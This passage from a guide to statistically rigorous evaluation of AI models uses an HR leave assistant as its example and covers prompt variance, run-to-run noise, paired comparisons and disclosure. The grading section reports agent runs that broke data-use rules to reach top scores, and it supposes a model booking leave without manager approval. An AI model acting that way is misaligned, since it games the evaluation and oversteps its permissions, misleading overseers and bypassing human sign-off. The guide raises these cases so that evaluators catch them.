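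| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 200 | 3 | 3,000 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 600 | 1 | 3,000 | 2.0 points |

With a single prompt, the standard error cannot fall below 3 points, no matter how many questions the team adds. Using too many prompts on too few questions is even worse. Repeating every run three times makes the average only slightly more precise, while using the same calls for new questions makes it much more precise. Repeats are still essential for measuring the noise floor.

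A team that already has 1,000 questions can do better by giving each question only one of the five prompts, so that each prompt covers 200 different questions. This averages the error from prompts over five prompts and the error from questions over 1,000 questions. The standard error is about 2.0 points for 1,000 calls.

These figures assume that the company wants to know how well the model performs across prompts in general. If the company has already chosen the prompt it will use, that prompt's effect is part of what it wants to measure, so Vp no longer counts as error. The score from the same 1,000 answers then has a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 3.3.

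A similar choice applies to the questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. Variation between questions adds to the margin of error only for the second measure. The HR team needs that measure because employees will ask new questions, so the team should expect a wider margin of error.

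The team can estimate its own values from a pilot. If it runs five prompts on the same 200 questions and their scores have a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, the variance is 0.0013. Noise contributes (Vip + Vr)/200, or 0.0004, which leaves 0.0009 for real differences between prompts. Five prompts give only a rough estimate, but subtracting the noise keeps the team from attributing all of the spread to the prompts.

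### How large these effects are in practice

*Measured or Real* (Li and Ni, 2026) measured the effect of prompts on 15 small open models. The main test used 2,365 multiple-choice science questions and 32 prompts, which combined four wordings, four orders of the answer options, and either zero or two solved examples. The table shows how much of the variation in a model's score came from each feature of the prompt.

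| Model | Range of scores | Wording | Option order | Solved examples | Combinations of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 8 points | 71% | 1% | 4% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26 points | 19% | 0% | 73% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 points | 29% | 0% | 41% | 29% |
| Falcon3-7B | 1.6 points | 7% | 69% | 1% | 23% |

The two smallest Qwen models are the same size and come from the same developer, but one was sensitive to wording and the other to solved examples. A team therefore can't assume these percentages apply to its own model. The size of the effect varies even more. The results for Llama-3.2-3B imply a Vp of about 0.026, nearly 30 times the illustrative value, while for Falcon3-7B it is below 0.0001. One prompt would be enough to estimate the average score of a model like Falcon3-7B.

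Prompts still affected which questions a model got right. Under a single prompt, at most 65% of the variation between questions reflected lasting differences in difficulty, and the rest depended on the prompt. A list of questions the assistant gets wrong is therefore unreliable if it is based on one prompt. For Falcon3-7B, the lasting share was 62%, which implies roughly 0.03 for Vi (lasting differences between questions) and 0.02 for Vip (the interaction between question and prompt), so the interaction is larger relative to Vi than in the illustration. Averaging over five prompts would raise the lasting share to about 89%.

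Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models across four benchmarks. The same model was clearly ahead with and without solved examples in 221 pairs, while adding examples clearly reversed the order in 16. On the science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B without examples and 16.6 points ahead with two. Averaging the two conditions puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead and hides the reversal. Li and Ni therefore recommend averaging over details that testers wouldn't state when reporting a result, such as wording, and giving separate results for conditions they would state, such as the number of examples.

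All but one of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, and the cause seems to be how the examples were laid out. The model's accuracy with two examples rose from 67% to 89% when they appeared as earlier turns of a chat instead of as text before the question. The HR team should check for a fault like this before concluding that a model handles examples badly. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones most companies use.

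The study gives no value for Vr because its software always chose the most likely option, so reruns gave identical answers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* measured variation between runs. It paired three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times on the flight-delay task. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above one that left on time. Among runs that followed the rules, scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095.

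With three runs each, a comparison of two harnesses on the same model put the weaker one ahead in 28–44% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a team needs about

16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

runs of each option. In a follow-up with a larger model, the results were as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller | 0.0091 | 21 |
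| Best and worst harness on the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness on the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

The harness gaps are the largest found, so a gap chosen in advance would probably be smaller and need more runs. There is also only one task, so variation between runs doesn't average out across questions. A few runs were still useful for getting a good program. Keeping the best of three runs that followed the rules raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as using the larger model did.

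Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent setups ten times on 500 programming tasks. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If the tasks vary independently, that standard deviation implies a Vr of at least 0.11, more than twice the illustrative value. Detecting a two-point improvement would then take about nine runs of each setup.

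### Giving both models the same questions

A comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions, because a hard question lowers both scores and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 questions once. Both are right on 122, only A on 14, only B on 30, and neither on 34, so B scores 76% and A scores 68%.

If the team treats the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 16.8. That leaves open the possibility that A is better. But only the 44 questions on which the models differ affect the gap, so the correct standard error is

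√[(30 + 14) − (30 − 14)²/200] / 200 = 3.3 points

and the interval is 1.6 to 14.4. The same answers now favour B clearly, at least for this prompt.

When comparing two models over several prompts and runs, the team can average each model's results on each question and find the difference between the two averages. Dividing the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error of the mean difference. Li and Ni use this method. It accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of prompts, so the result holds only for the prompts in the test.

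In terms of the variance formula, sharing questions removes part of Vi. If c is the correlation between how hard the two models find the questions, and each prompt affects the two models independently, then

variance of the gap = 2 × [Vp/P + (1 − c) × Vi/N + Vip/(NP) + Vr/(NPR)]

With five prompts and 200 questions, the standard error of the gap between the two models is 4.2 points if they get separate questions, and 2.8 points if they share questions and c = 0.8. Sharing prompts also cancels part of Vp if each prompt helps both models equally, but the reversals that Li and Ni found are a reason not to count on that.

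Both models should still get the same set of prompts unless the team is tuning a separate prompt for each. Li and Ni split each model's prompts into two halves and compared the model with itself. When they pooled results from prompts with and without solved examples, they found a false winner in 18.7% of cases. When they required the same winner in both conditions, the rate was 3.6%. More questions would not have prevented these errors, because the two halves contained different prompts.

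To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of four points, the company needs a standard error of about 1.4 points. If it has chosen one prompt for each model, it needs about 1,000 shared questions under the illustrative values. If it wants a conclusion that holds for prompts in general, it needs about 20 prompts on more than 500 questions, or about 10,000 calls to each model. With 200 questions and one prompt for each model, it could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. If the result is unclear and the company can't collect more questions, it has no good reason to pay for B.

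### Running and grading the test

A pilot on a few questions can reveal faults before the full test is run. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a provider may serve a compressed version of the model, allow less context or use the wrong chat template. A large difference is worth investigating, though it may arise because the developer used a different test harness.

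The team should alternate between the two models instead of testing A on Monday and B on Tuesday. *Identical Runs, Different Results* ran its smaller and larger models mostly on consecutive days, so it could not rule out that a change at the provider had affected the gap. That explanation is unlikely, because an earlier overlapping test found a gain of similar size.

The same grader should mark both models' answers without seeing which model wrote them. If the grader is another model, its instructions have to stay fixed, and people should check a sample of its decisions. They should also read some of the transcripts, including high-scoring ones. In the flight-delay study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about which data they could use, including the seven highest-scoring runs. A model might also appear to handle more leave requests because it books them without the manager's approval. The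 report should therefore give rule violations next to the success rate.

### What the report should disclose

Readers of a test result often can't tell how much of it is due to chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks that found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Several proposals from 2026 would make results easier to check. Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes how the harness runs actions, which tools it offers, how it manages context, when it retries or stops, what it records, how it checks results, and which actions need a person's permission. The NAAIMES guidance covers prompts, settings, graders and records. A company could fit the combined list on two pages.

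| Disclose | For the leave assistant, for example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and threshold | Typical accuracy, and B must lead by four points |
| Questions | 1,000 from March to August, how the team chose them, and who wrote the expected answers |
| Model and provider | Exact version, provider, dates of the test, and whether safeguards were on |
| Prompts | Full text of every system prompt and template, including those the team rejected |
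| Tuning | Number of prompts tried for each model, and on which questions |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits, number of runs |
| Documents and harness | Version of the policy files, search settings, tools, retries, time limits |
| Grader | Rules or judge prompt, and its agreement with people |
| Results | The gap with its interval, scores by type of question, refusals and rule violations |
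| Records | Complete inputs, outputs and verdicts, with the version of the test code |

A company can omit confidential prompts and employees' questions from a public version of the test record, but its staff need the complete record to repeat the test.

According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the EU's code of practice sets three requirements for model evaluations. The result must reflect what the test set out to measure and not a fault in the test (internal validity), it must hold outside the test (external validity), and other people must be able to reproduce the evaluation. The code is for developers of general-purpose models, but a buyer can ask a vendor how its figures meet these requirements.

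NIST wrote its voluntary draft guidance on benchmark tests partly for companies that deploy models. NIST's January 2026 announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, so the team may want to watch a few employees use each model before it decides.

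### Testing every change

Testing should continue after the purchase, with a regression test after every change to the prompt, model, effort setting, retrieval or harness. A regression test repeats a fixed set of questions to check that the assistant still does what it did before.

If the company changes the model and the prompt together, it should test all four combinations.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
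|---|---|---|
| Old model | 82% | 83% |
| New model | 79% | 87% |

In this example, a team that tried the new model only with the old prompt would have rejected it. A team that tested only the final combination would have seen a five-point gain without knowing that it depended on the new prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend the same two-by-two design as the minimum for separating the effect of a model from that of a harness.

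An upgrade can break some answers even if the average score rises, so the team should read the answers that have become wrong. One of them might disclose a colleague's medical details. The team also has to allow for chance. If the assistant has a 95% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, it will fail about five in a typical run even if nothing has changed. The chance of no failures is only 0.6%, so a rule that blocks a release after any failure would block almost every release.

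A better rule is to rerun each failed question ten times and investigate if it fails at least three of them. A question whose success rate is still 95% would trigger an investigation about 1% of the time. If its success rate had dropped to 50%, it would trigger one about 95% of the time. For actions that must never happen, such as booking leave for the wrong employee, a single confirmed failure should stop the release.

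Whenever an employee reports a wrong answer, the team can add the question to the test set to catch the same fault if it returns. The team should also hide some questions from whoever edits the prompt. The range of questions matters as much as their number, as Anthropic found with its length limit for Claude Code. When the team changes the questions or the grader, it should give the test a new version number and run the current assistant on it again. Otherwise, if the new test is harder, the team may think the assistant has got worse.

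*Identical Runs, Different Results* points out that the software build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time without the involvement of the company using it, even if the model's name stays the same. Running a small set of questions every week with a fixed prompt can catch a large decline in scores. With 50 questions a week, though, a fall from 90% to 85% would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the team should look at the trend over several weeks. Wang and colleagues store every run in a database with its scores, so runs can be compared long after the original test.
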